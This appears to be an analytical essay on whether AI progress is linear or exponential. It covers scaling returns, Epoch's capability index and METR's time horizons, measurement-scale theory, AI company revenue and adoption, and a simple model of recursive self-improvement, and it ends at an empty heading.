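
If the exponent s is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a cut of about 11%.

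| Training compute | Reducible error left | Removed by the latest tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | |
| 10 | 89.1% | 10.9 points |
| 100 | 79.4% | 9.7 points |
| 1,000 | 70.8% | 8.6 points |
| 10,000 | 63.1% | 7.7 points |

Halving the reducible error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes between eight and nine years. The error falls by nearly 8% each year, which looks almost like a straight line over a few years. The table doesn't directly measure usefulness, because a small cut in prediction error can still make a large difference to what a model can do.

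The argument for linear progress follows from these returns. Capability depends on the logarithm of resources, and resources have grown exponentially, so capability has risen in a straight line. On this view, it is a mistake either to expect capability to multiply along with spending or to conclude from the small gain per extra dollar that progress has stopped. Scores keep rising as long as inputs keep multiplying, though they rise more slowly if inputs multiply more slowly.

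### Better algorithms and falling prices

Algorithmic efficiency, like spending, is growing exponentially. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold every year as algorithms improve. A model that cost $100 million in compute to train would cost about $17 million a year later and $3 million the year after that. Combined with a 4.5-fold annual increase in compute, this gives an effective increase of about 26-fold a year, and more than half of the progress would continue without any growth in compute.

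Compute alone is even less likely to explain recent progress. By the formula above, raising the score from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 to Claude Fable 5.2's 174 without better algorithms would have taken about 60,000 times the training compute. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, it would have increased less than 40-fold between the two releases. Most of the improvement must have come from better methods, including reasoning training, unless the returns to compute are much higher than estimated from the Llama models.

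Ho and colleagues' estimates for the three model families range from a fourfold to a twentyfold efficiency gain per year, with a full uncertainty range of 1 to 50 times. At the low end of that range, compute would explain nearly all the progress, and at the high end very little of it. Each family had only four models, and none was a reasoning model. The equation also assumes that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally, which Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test.

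Prices for using AI have fallen even faster than the compute needed to train it. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five benchmarks. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports, for example, that OpenAI's o3 answered 81% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at an average cost of $0.30 per question, and that less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop. Across the benchmarks, the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of DNA sequencing, which fell fastest among the other technologies they looked at, dropped 1.84-fold a year.

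Emberson and Roodman counted how much text each model produced as well as the price of that text, which matters because reasoning models write far more before they answer. An older figure in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* covers only the price. A million tokens (short pieces of text) from a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, but a customer's bill would have fallen by less if the cheaper model needed more tokens per answer.

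Prices fall fastest when an ability is new. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, costs fall by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a level of performance and by 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. One possible reason is that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up, in which case some of the early drop comes from lost profit rather than better technology. Companies may also train cheap models specifically for well-known benchmarks, which would make them look closer to the older, expensive models than they are in ordinary use.

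Even if the price figures are exact, they don't contradict the argument for linear progress, because they describe levels that AI has already reached and the argument is about the next one. Attempts to reach that next level are getting more expensive. Hindustan Times also reports Epoch's estimate that the cost of training frontier models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Falling prices do help at the frontier, though, because a company or customer with a fixed budget can let a model reason for longer or try more often.

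The estimate of sixfold efficiency gains is a stronger reply, but it is also consistent with capability growing as the logarithm of inputs. It shows that much of the exponential growth in inputs comes from researchers' better ideas, so progress depends less on spending than the cost of training suggests. The two sides disagree mainly about whether researchers would keep finding such ideas if compute grew more slowly.

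### If spending growth slows

Companies test new algorithms by training models with them, which takes compute. If compute grows more slowly, researchers can run fewer large experiments than they otherwise would, and algorithms might improve more slowly too. Ho and colleagues' equation gives the pace of the index in two extreme cases, one where algorithms improve as fast as before and one where they slow down in proportion to compute growth.

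| Growth in training compute | Index points a year if algorithms keep their pace | Index points a year if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times a year, as before | 13 | 13 |
| 2.5 times a year | 11 | 8 |
| 1.3 times a year | 8 | 2 |
| None | 7 | 0 |

The third row is roughly what would happen if spending stopped growing. If compute has grown 4.5-fold a year while its cost grew 3.5-fold, each year a dollar has bought about 1.3 times as much compute as the year before. The best score rose by about 37 points in the just over two years between the first reasoning models and Claude Fable 5.2. The next 37 points would take between four and five years at 8 points a year, and more than sixteen years at 2 points a year.

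Slower growth in the index doesn't rule out exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a pace of 8 points a year would mean a doubling every seven or eight months, about the same as METR's original trend.

Growth in the supply of compute has already slowed once. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Over the same period, progress on the index sped up from 6 points a year to 14. This is hard to explain if compute alone drives progress, and fits better with the view that new methods matter more. But total capacity is an imperfect guide to how much compute goes into the best models. Companies can devote a larger share of their chips to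 one training run, and reasoning training gave them a new way to turn compute into higher scores.

If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold, the two sides could probably go on disagreeing about the same scores for another year or two. The table's two predictions for that case, 11 and 8 points a year, would differ by only 3 points after a year. Epoch's uncertainty about a single frontier model is as large, since its 90% range for Claude Fable 5 runs from about 159 to 166.

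## Why the shape of the curve depends on the scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that Epoch's linear index and METR's exponential time horizon show almost the same trend on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself. If he is right, whether AI progress is exponential or linear depends on the unit of progress, and the data don't determine which unit to use.

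### Places, degrees and metres

In the 1940s the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by how much one can change the numbers without changing what they mean. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) describes his scheme before criticising it. Three of his types matter here.

| Scale | Everyday example | Changes that keep the meaning | Strongest claim it supports |
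|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Any that keep the order | "Newer models are better" |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding another | "Progress is speeding up" |
| Ratio | Length in metres | Multiplying by a positive constant | "Progress doubles every year" |

Finishing places in a race give only the order, so the runner in second place may have finished a second or an hour behind the winner. Degrees Celsius are equal steps, but 0°C is only the freezing point of water, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. Zero metres means no length, so two metres is twice as long as one metre, and the ratio is the same in feet.

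Suppose an oven's temperature, read once a minute, goes 10, 20, 40, 80°C. These readings double every minute only because of where Celsius puts its zero. In Fahrenheit they are 50, 68, 104 and 176, and the ratios between them are 1.36, 1.53 and 1.69. The temperature is speeding up on both scales, because each step is twice the one before: 10, 20 and 40 degrees in Celsius, and 18, 36 and 72 in Fahrenheit. "Speeding up" therefore needs an interval scale, while "exponential", in the strict sense of multiplying by the same factor each period, needs a ratio scale. In a looser sense of "exponential", only the steps have to multiply by the same factor, and this holds in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The exponential curve in Epoch's comparison was exponential in this looser sense, because its formula has an added constant.

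An ordinal scale only ranks models, so it can't show whether progress is speeding up. If three successive models score 10, 20 and 30, progress looks steady. Squaring the scores keeps the models in the same order but gives 100, 400 and 900, so progress seems to speed up. Taking square roots also keeps the order but gives 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5, so progress seems to slow down.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a capability score from item response theory, the method behind Epoch's index, as an example of an interval scale with an arbitrary zero. The record on the index has risen from 126 to 174, or 38%, but that percentage is meaningless because it depends on where zero is set. Lewis points out that an early version of the index put GPT-5 at 2.7 instead of 150. Ratios are meaningful for METR's horizon because it is measured in minutes, which have a true zero,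 though twice as many minutes of human work may not mean twice as much capability.

### One picture on two axes

Lewis replotted METR's results using each model's raw score, the share of tasks it completed, instead of its horizon. The scores rise in a straight line until about 2024 and in a steeper straight line afterwards, as the horizon does on a logarithmic axis. He finds that about 6 points of raw score correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The table applies this rule to an invented starting point.

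| Share of tasks completed | 40% | 46% | 52% | 58% | 64% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |

A chart of the first row would suggest steady improvement and a chart of the second would suggest explosive growth, though both rows come from the same passes and failures. The figure of 6 points probably comes from the range of task lengths. METR's original tasks take people between one second and 30 hours, a range of nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of them, so a model that mastered tasks twice as long would gain about 6 points.

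The index's trend also matches the horizon's. When Epoch launched the index, it estimated that 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon, so a gain of 14 points a year means a doubling roughly every four months. A commenter on Lewis's essay argues that linear progress on such an index amounts to exponential improvement. In the index's formula, when capability rises linearly, the odds of success on a benchmark grow exponentially, at a rate that depends on the benchmark. With Epoch's slopes, a 14-point gain multiplies the odds by about 3 on WeirdML and by about 19 on ARC-AGI.

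None of this makes METR's exponential a trick of plotting. METR timed people independently of the AI models, and the models' success could have turned out to fall with the length of a task in some quite different way. Lewis accepts that the pattern is a real finding and looks for its cause in people. He suggests that the time a person needs rises exponentially with the difficulty of the task:

human time = c × 10^(difficulty − ability).

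Under this formula, each extra unit of difficulty makes a task take ten times as long, and a more able person needs a fixed fraction of a less able person's time. For example, Lewis could recall a product from the 12-times table much faster than a child could work it out, but he would need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer far sooner. Studies of how long people take on tests, from reaction times to untimed online questionnaires, generally find that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve and that differences in ability act as multipliers.

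Now let the difficulty of the tasks an AI completes half the time rise by a fixed amount v each year. After t years its horizon is

h(t) = h(0) × 10^(vt),

which is exponential, with a doubling time of 0.30/v years. If v is 1, the horizon grows tenfold a year and doubles every 3.6 months. Nothing about the AI has sped up. The minutes explode because people slow down so sharply on hard problems. Timing a faster group of people would divide every horizon by the same number and leave the doubling time alone.

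The formula can't prove that progress is linear, because nobody has measured difficulty separately from the time people take. Lewis concedes that the numbers are consistent with either linear or exponential progress. Human eyes and ears respond roughly to the logarithm of brightness and loudness, and intuitions about ability may compress large differences in the same way. If they do, the time people take is the accurate measure, and progress only feels steady because our intuitions compress it.

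### If minutes measured capability

Lewis tests that possibility by taking the minutes literally. He gives Anthropic's Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. (METR's January figure for Opus 4.5, from before its March correction, was 320.) The table compares the gap between the two models with all the progress since GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds.

| Step | Minutes gained | Doublings |
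|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) to Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 293 | 13.1 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 426 | 1.3 |

Measured in minutes, one upgrade, released three months after the previous model, was a larger advance than all earlier AI research combined, including the invention of language models and reasoning training. Measured in doublings, it was a tenth as large as the progress since GPT-2. Hardly anyone who used both models would accept the first description.

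The oddity comes from exponential growth itself, because any quantity that doubles every T months gains as much in the latest T months as in all the time before. Lewis gives other examples from the same series. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the halfway point between GPT-2 and GPT-5.4 falls near o3. The size of the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 also depends on the measurement. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66, and at the low end the step shrinks to less than half an hour. On the 80% horizon, Lewis calculates that the step was only 40% as large as all the progress up to Opus 4.5.

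His argument uses intuition about the size of gaps to reject a measurement. This can be reasonable, because people can often rank large gaps without a unit for them. Most would agree that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do, though they would struggle to say whether China and Turkey differ more than Turkey and Norway. Comparing one model upgrade with the whole earlier history of AI is easy, like the first of these comparisons.

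If ability is measured in minutes, a doctoral student is many factors of ten ahead of a child learning times tables. An AI could then be a hundred times better than the average physicist and still be nowhere near the best, a consequence of describing progress as exponential that enthusiasts may not want. Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915.

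### Where the index gets its equal steps

Epoch AI's documentation describes its index's scale as linear, so that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the function Epoch chose to connect scores with capability, not from the scores.

Suppose three successive models score 50%, 90% and 99% on a benchmark. Epoch's S-shaped function works in log-odds, which makes the two steps nearly equal, so progress looks steady. If the function instead had the score rise in proportion to capability until it reached 100%, the second step would be less than a quarter of the first, and progress would seem to have almost stopped. Ho and colleagues tried both kinds of function in the paper behind the index. According to Lewis, one accounted for 86% of the variation in scores and the other for 87%, too small a difference to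 choose between them. In chess, game results did give a reason to choose. The rating system once used a different function, which players replaced because weaker players were winning more often than it predicted.

Lewis considers this a fairly small problem for the index's overall picture. Replacing every score with the model's rank hardly changes the chart, since scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97. That similarity is also a reason for caution, because ranks are a terrible measure of speed. If every company but one gave up, and the last one had a much better model in its laboratory, releasing that model in one go would raise the top rank by one, whereas releasing a hundred small upgrades on the way there would raise it by a hundred. AI would end up in the same place either way.

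He sees a similar danger in the way benchmarks appear. Designers write new tests to distinguish between the models available at the time, so the supply of tests depends on the models. Epoch's method can separate the effect of the tests from that of the models only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

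The ranking of models has good support. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single dimension dominates the scores, because models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once. A model with a higher index score is very probably better at most of what the benchmarks test. But a consistent ranking across benchmarks doesn't show how large the gap between two models is.

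People's impressions of new models don't settle the question either. Ho and colleagues found that the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had been more impressed by the earlier one. They suggested that the later change was less noticeable because more models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that the early estimates were unreliable because they were based on little data. Lewis's explanation is that the sizes of the gaps came from the assumptions in Ho and colleagues' model, so there was no reason for them to match people's impressions.

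Even a scale with perfectly equal steps might measure the wrong thing. Chess ratings are a sound measure of the chance of winning. The best programs now never lose to a human, so their odds of winning are practically infinite, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess. They win so reliably largely because they avoid the clear mistakes that people make. Similarly, a perfect scale for performance on benchmark questions would not show how much better a model had become at mathematics or programming.

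### Did progress really speed up in 2024?

Both measures bend in 2024, and people often treat each as confirmation of the other. Lewis suspects that the bend may come partly from the tests. *a benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of about the same difficulty separate models very sharply, but only near that difficulty. A test with more varied questions covers a wider range of models but is less precise at each level. A steadily improving model's score would therefore rise quickly on the first test and slowly on the second.

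Using Epoch's data, Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, or about twice as sharply without the part of the fit that pulls those estimates towards zero. Sharper benchmarks can't bend the index by themselves, because Epoch corrects for sharpness by estimating a separate slope for each benchmark. Lewis argues that the subjects of the tests also matter. Most of the new ones covered mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are best at. As these tests joined the pool, "general capability" came to reflect those skills more, and scores rose faster for the models that had them.

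For the time horizon, Lewis points to the transition between two of METR's task families. The shortest tasks are single steps from a programmer's work, and the longer ones require many steps in a row. If a model completes one step 90% of the time, it completes ten in a row 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If the single-step rate rises to 95%, the ten-step rate rises to 60%, so a 5-point gain on the short task becomes a 25-point gain on the long one. Steady progress should therefore look like acceleration once the longer tasks become the main test. Lewis finds the bend in the curve close to that point, at a raw score of around 25%.

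His account also explains why crediting Opus 4.6 with the easy tasks it had failed shortened its 50% horizon, an odd result from METR's own checks. A single curve fitted to two families that need different slopes gets a slope somewhere in between. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve can fit the steeper family more closely, and that family crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Models had passed Fithian's stretch of easy task lengths by early 2025, but this distortion would last, because models would stay on the steeper part for as long as METR tested them mainly on long tasks. Continued fast growth after 2024 is therefore consistent with it. The timing is weak evidence against it, since GPT-4's horizon was already 3.5 minutes in March 2023, well beyond the 30 seconds of the longest single-step task, and eight months later a newer version had reached only 3.6 minutes.

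The speed-up that Epoch AI found persisted under four ways of selecting and spacing the models. One of these filled in daily values between releases so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress, which addresses the problem of the hundred small upgrades. But none of the four changed the mix of tests, so they can't rule out Lewis's explanation.

WeirdML, the only measure on which Epoch found no speed-up, fits Lewis's account and Epoch's equally well. Lewis notes that it is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, so neither of the distortions he describes should affect it. In Epoch's mathematics score, the only component from before 2024 also separates models 30 to 40% less sharply than the later ones. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if Epoch's method had corrected for everything properly, and older benchmarks may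 seem to separate models less sharply only because most of the models tested on them are recent ones that score near the top. The most direct test available would be to recalculate the index from the older benchmarks alone, but Lewis didn't run it because so little data might also hide a real change of pace.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. The tilt towards reasoning skills that Lewis proposes could steepen the index only if models were gaining those skills quickly, and Epoch warns that the speed-up may not extend beyond mathematics and programming. His hypothesis weakens the claim of a speed-up across AI more than the claim of a speed-up on tasks a computer can grade. It also means that the index and the horizon shouldn't count as independent evidence. Epoch's separate lines for reasoning models don't show what caused the speed-up. Epoch says companies began using more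 computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning within the same few months, and Lewis says the tests changed at about that time too.

### Useful without equal steps

Statisticians have long objected to Stevens's rules as a guide to practice. Velleman and Wilkinson describe a conference reception at which guests received numbered tickets in order of arrival, starting with 1, and number 126 won a raffle. One guest compared the winning number with her own, treating it as a label, and then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, treating it as a count. Both uses were right, and Velleman and Wilkinson conclude that the type of scale depends on the question as well as on the numbers.

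The same goes for minutes. If someone wants to know how long a programming job they can hand to an AI, the horizon is a ratio scale, and its growth has been exponential. As a measure of intelligence, the same minutes may only rank AIs in order. METR's chart can therefore be right about job length without showing how much more intelligent AI has become.

A measure can therefore forecast well even if its steps don't represent equal gains in capability. A prediction that the horizon will reach one working month by a certain date is about the horizon itself, and later models can prove it wrong. Velleman and Wilkinson argue more generally that methods forbidden by Stevens's rules have often produced useful results. Lewis replies that forecasters usually go beyond the measure by picking a threshold, such as a one-month horizon, and treating it as the point at which AI transforms work. The trend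 line then looks rigorous, but the conclusion depends on the threshold, which lacks the same support.

A more ambitious reply is that time is the right unit because employers pay for labour by the hour, so an AI that can do tasks twice as long might be worth roughly twice as much. Lewis thinks this helps only a little. As horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's estimates of AI's effect on software developers' productivity went from a loss of about 20% to, with many caveats, a gain of about 20%. The fivefold rise in the horizon came with a much smaller and less certain change in productivity. He also thinks that AI agents have transformed programming, though the horizon stayed on its trend while they did.

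The measures may improve, as thermometers did. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures people want to measure, and because neither liquid expands perfectly evenly, thermometers made from them disagree slightly. Physicists arrived at a temperature scale by correcting instruments and theory against each other over a long period. Lewis allows that the measurement of AI might develop the same way. Studying AI also has some advantages over studying human intelligence, since an AI model doesn't tire and researchers can reset it or remove parts of it.

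He sees two obstacles. Thermometers with different liquids gave nearly the same readings, whereas AI measures differ in the basic shape of the curve. Thermometer makers also had fixed points in nature, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, while the two fixed points of Epoch's index are conventions that don't correspond to anything outside it. Velleman and Wilkinson recall the statistician John Tukey's thought experiment about a badly calibrated postal scale that ranks parcels correctly but gets their weights wrong. Tukey would convert its readings back to a scale that behaves simply. One can check the result, because two identical parcels should together weigh twice as much as one. Nobody knows how to do a similar check for the capability of AI models.

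### What a percentage can claim

A percentage fits none of Stevens's types well, although it looks like the strongest scale of all because it seems to have both a true zero and a true end. Velleman and Wilkinson point out that you can't even shift percentages by a constant, since adding 5 points to 97% gives an impossible 102%. A count of completed items also leaves out how large each item is. Stevens's table of examples, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores under ordinal scales, along with street numbers and the hardness of minerals. He listed standard scores, the kind used for IQ, under interval scales, but with a question mark.

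A countdown can therefore rank models at most, and even the ranking can depend on how its publisher weights different abilities. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains of the AGI score of Hendrycks and his co-authors, so it ranks higher under any weights. But when two models have different strengths, the publisher's weights decide which is closer to AGI. Suppose two models differ only in mathematics and memory storage, where one scores 10 and 0 and the other scores 5 and 5. Equal weights produce a tie, doubling the weight of memory storage puts the second model ahead, and doubling the weight of mathematics puts the first ahead.

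Thompson's running total for the whole field avoids this problem. A reader can take 99% to mean that he considers AI further along than when he wrote 88%. But the numbers don't show that those 11 points represent a quarter as much progress as the 40 points before them, or that 1% remains. They also can't show whether progress slowed down or sped up, which is why points and log-odds could give opposite answers from the same log. Extrapolating a date requires equal steps, so the date depends on whatever step sizes Thompson happened to choose.

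Publishers could do more to justify their numbers. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends that evaluators publish a card stating, among other things, what a higher score is supposed to mean. In a comment on Lewis's essay, a company called Q16 describes another approach. It plans to publish a quarterly number between 0 and 1, compiled from a panel's answers to concrete questions about what has changed. Q16 intends the number as a collective probability judgement about how near AI is to a defined threshold, not as a measure of capability. Probabilities do have a meaningful zero and meaningful multiples, and Q16 would also publish the panel's disagreements. The company admits that it hasn't worked out how to define the threshold.

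## Revenue, adoption and AI's effect on its own development

Revenue is measured in dollars, so its scale clearly has a true zero and equal steps. But it reflects how much customers will pay for AI rather than how capable AI is, and it can rise or fall with prices and competition while the models stay the same.

### Anthropic's slow quarter

AI companies usually announce a run rate, which projects current sales over a whole year. They typically calculate it by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's figures are its own and have not been audited.

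| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Doubling time since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About $1 billion | |
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | 3.8 months |
| 6 April 2026 | Over $30 billion | 1.8 months |
| May 2026 | Over $47 billion | About 2 months |
| 30 September 2026 | About $71 billion | About 7½ months |
| End of October 2026 | About $81 billion | About 5 months |

The first figure comes second-hand from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and the last two are in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Over the 22 months, the run rate doubled every three and a half months on average. That looks exponential overall, but the individual doubling times range from under two months to more than seven.

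In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus for its stock market listing that included its booked revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* lists $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.6 billion for 2025, a 9.4-fold rise followed by an 11.9-fold one. Auditors have to check the annual accounts in such a prospectus, but not the quarterly ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that an amended version added the third quarter of 2026.

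| Quarter | Revenue | Dollars added | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | | |
| Fourth, 2025 | About $2.0 billion | $0.6 billion | About 45% |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $2.7 billion | About 130% |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

The figure for the end of 2025 is that year's total minus the other quarters. The accounts support the run rates. Four times the latest quarter's revenue is $68 billion, slightly below the run rate at the end of that quarter, as expected when sales are rising.

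Growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Extending the first two quarters of the year exponentially would have given a forecast of $28 billion, while a straight line would have given $18.4 billion, much closer to the actual $17.0 billion. But growth had been about as slow at the end of 2025, and sales then more than doubled in each of the next two quarters, so one slow quarter is poor evidence that the trend has changed.

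Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back would raise growth only from 47% to 52%, so most of the slowdown has another cause. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's programming tool and other products is nearing saturation. Mowshowitz (2026), writing in late October in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up again. The run rate rose by 14% that month. If that continued, quarterly growth would be 48%, almost exactly the third quarter's 47%, so the October figure is not evidence for either saturation or a pickup in growth.

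### OpenAI's revenue and its sources

OpenAI hasn't published accounts like these. Its recent figures come from statements to investors and from leaks.

| Measure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate, August 2026 | Over $40 billion | News report |
| Run rate, September 2026 | About $50 billion | OpenAI, to investors |
| Run rate, late September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
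| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | One unnamed source |
| Run rate, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

Fortune (2026) cites Bloomberg for the August figure, and *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports what the company told investors. The $70 billion comes from Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, and doesn't fit the other figures. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that annualised revenue grew 70% during the third quarter, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026). If annualised revenue ended the quarter at $50 billion, it began at about $29 billion and averaged about $40 billion. That is about $10 billion for the quarter, which matches the revenue in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Ending at $70 billion would imply nearly $14 billion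 for the quarter.

OpenAI's revenue growth then stopped, at least for a while. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports that the revenue run rate at the end of November was roughly the same as two months earlier, and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. If it had kept growing at the third quarter's pace, it would have reached about $71 billion. The unnamed insiders largely blame the weak reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. A company's growth can stall like this when customers prefer a rival's product, even if the technology as a whole is advancing steadily.

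The two companies' revenue totals aren't directly comparable because Anthropic counts the full value of its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The difference matters less for growth rates if neither company changes its method or mix of partners.

### Adoption and output

The share of US firms using AI has risen far more slowly than revenue. On the same US Census question, it rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months. After another eight months, the share would be 26% if growth were linear, and 27% if it were exponential or followed an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. That difference would be hard to detect in a survey. After two years, the share would be 34% with linear growth, 40% with exponential growth and 37% with the S-curve.

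Revenue can multiply while adoption rises slowly, because revenue also depends on how much each customer buys. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the number of customers bringing Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months. It also gives a "net revenue retention" of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. The Census question counts a firm once, whether one employee uses a chatbot or the whole company depends on AI agents.

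Spending on AI can grow without firms getting much more done. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

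One would expect the largest effect in software, where estimates vary with what researchers measure. METR's studies of developers now point to a tentative gain of about 20%, but technical workers METR surveyed in 2026 estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

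Code output can grow much faster than the number of finished programs because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a program takes 100 hours to release, with 30 spent writing code and 70 on other work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. If AI makes the writing eight times as fast, the total falls to about 74 hours, so the same team can release 36% more programs. Even if writing the code took no time at all, the team could release only 43% more.

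Anthropic's annual revenue has grown roughly exponentially, though growth in the latest quarter was closer to linear. Several curves fit the adoption data equally well. The productivity studies use such different methods that combining their results into one curve would mean little.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

The same productivity gains could speed up AI development when the programmers work at AI companies. If each model helps to build the next one sooner, each doubling of capability could take less time than the last, and growth would be superexponential.

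Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings last 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. After n doublings, the time elapsed is

40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months.

| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | Total growth | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
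| 10 | 26.1 | About a thousandfold | 6 weeks |
| 20 | 35.1 | About a millionfold | 15 days |
| 50 | 39.8 | About 10¹⁵-fold | 15 hours |
| 100 | 39.999 | About 10³⁰-fold | 5 minutes |

The schedule for reaching an infinite time horizon is absurd, even though such a horizon isn't absurd in itself. Engineers would have to design, train and test a system twice as good in 15 hours, and later in five minutes. Experiments take time and chips take months to make, so the 10% rule must break down before month 40, though it might still describe the first several doublings well. The formula stops giving an answer at month 40, but nothing about AI makes that date special.

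The date is also very sensitive to the assumed rate of shrinking. If each doubling took 5% less time instead of 10%, the formula would end in 80 months instead of 40. But the first three doublings would take 11.4 months instead of 10.8, a difference of about 17 days. METR's usual error for one model is a factor of about two, or a whole doubling, so nearly a year of its data couldn't distinguish the two rates.

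### When a feedback loop is strong enough

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, show why an explosion wouldn't necessarily follow. If each new idea were harder to find than the last, progress could slow even if AI did all the research.

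Their argument is easiest to follow with an equation for algorithmic efficiency, A, which is higher when a company needs less training compute to reach a given capability. In the simplest case, with the number of researchers and the amount of compute fixed,

dA/dt = cA^e.

The left side is the speed at which A improves, and c is a constant. The exponent e is an elasticity, the percentage by which that speed rises when A rises by 1%. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−e) times as long as the one before.

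| Elasticity e | Each doubling compared with the last | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 11% longer | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | Same length | Exponential |
| 1.15 | 10% shorter | Superexponential |

The 10% example therefore assumes a constant elasticity of about 1.15. Exponential growth also need not be the rare coincidence it seems to be in the table, which holds inputs fixed. Companies that multiply their researchers and chips every year can sustain exponential growth with an elasticity below 1.

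Cunningham and colleagues split the elasticity into two parts. The first comes from earlier discoveries, which can make later ones easier or harder. The second comes from AI's own work, since better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. This second part equals the effect of algorithms on capability multiplied by the effect of capability on research. Suppose earlier discoveries contribute 0.3, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.3%. The second part is then 2 × 0.3, or 0.6, and the total is 0.9. If AI becomes slightly more useful for research, so that the 0.3% rises to 0.4%, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up without extra researchers or chips.

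### Fifteen per cent per index point

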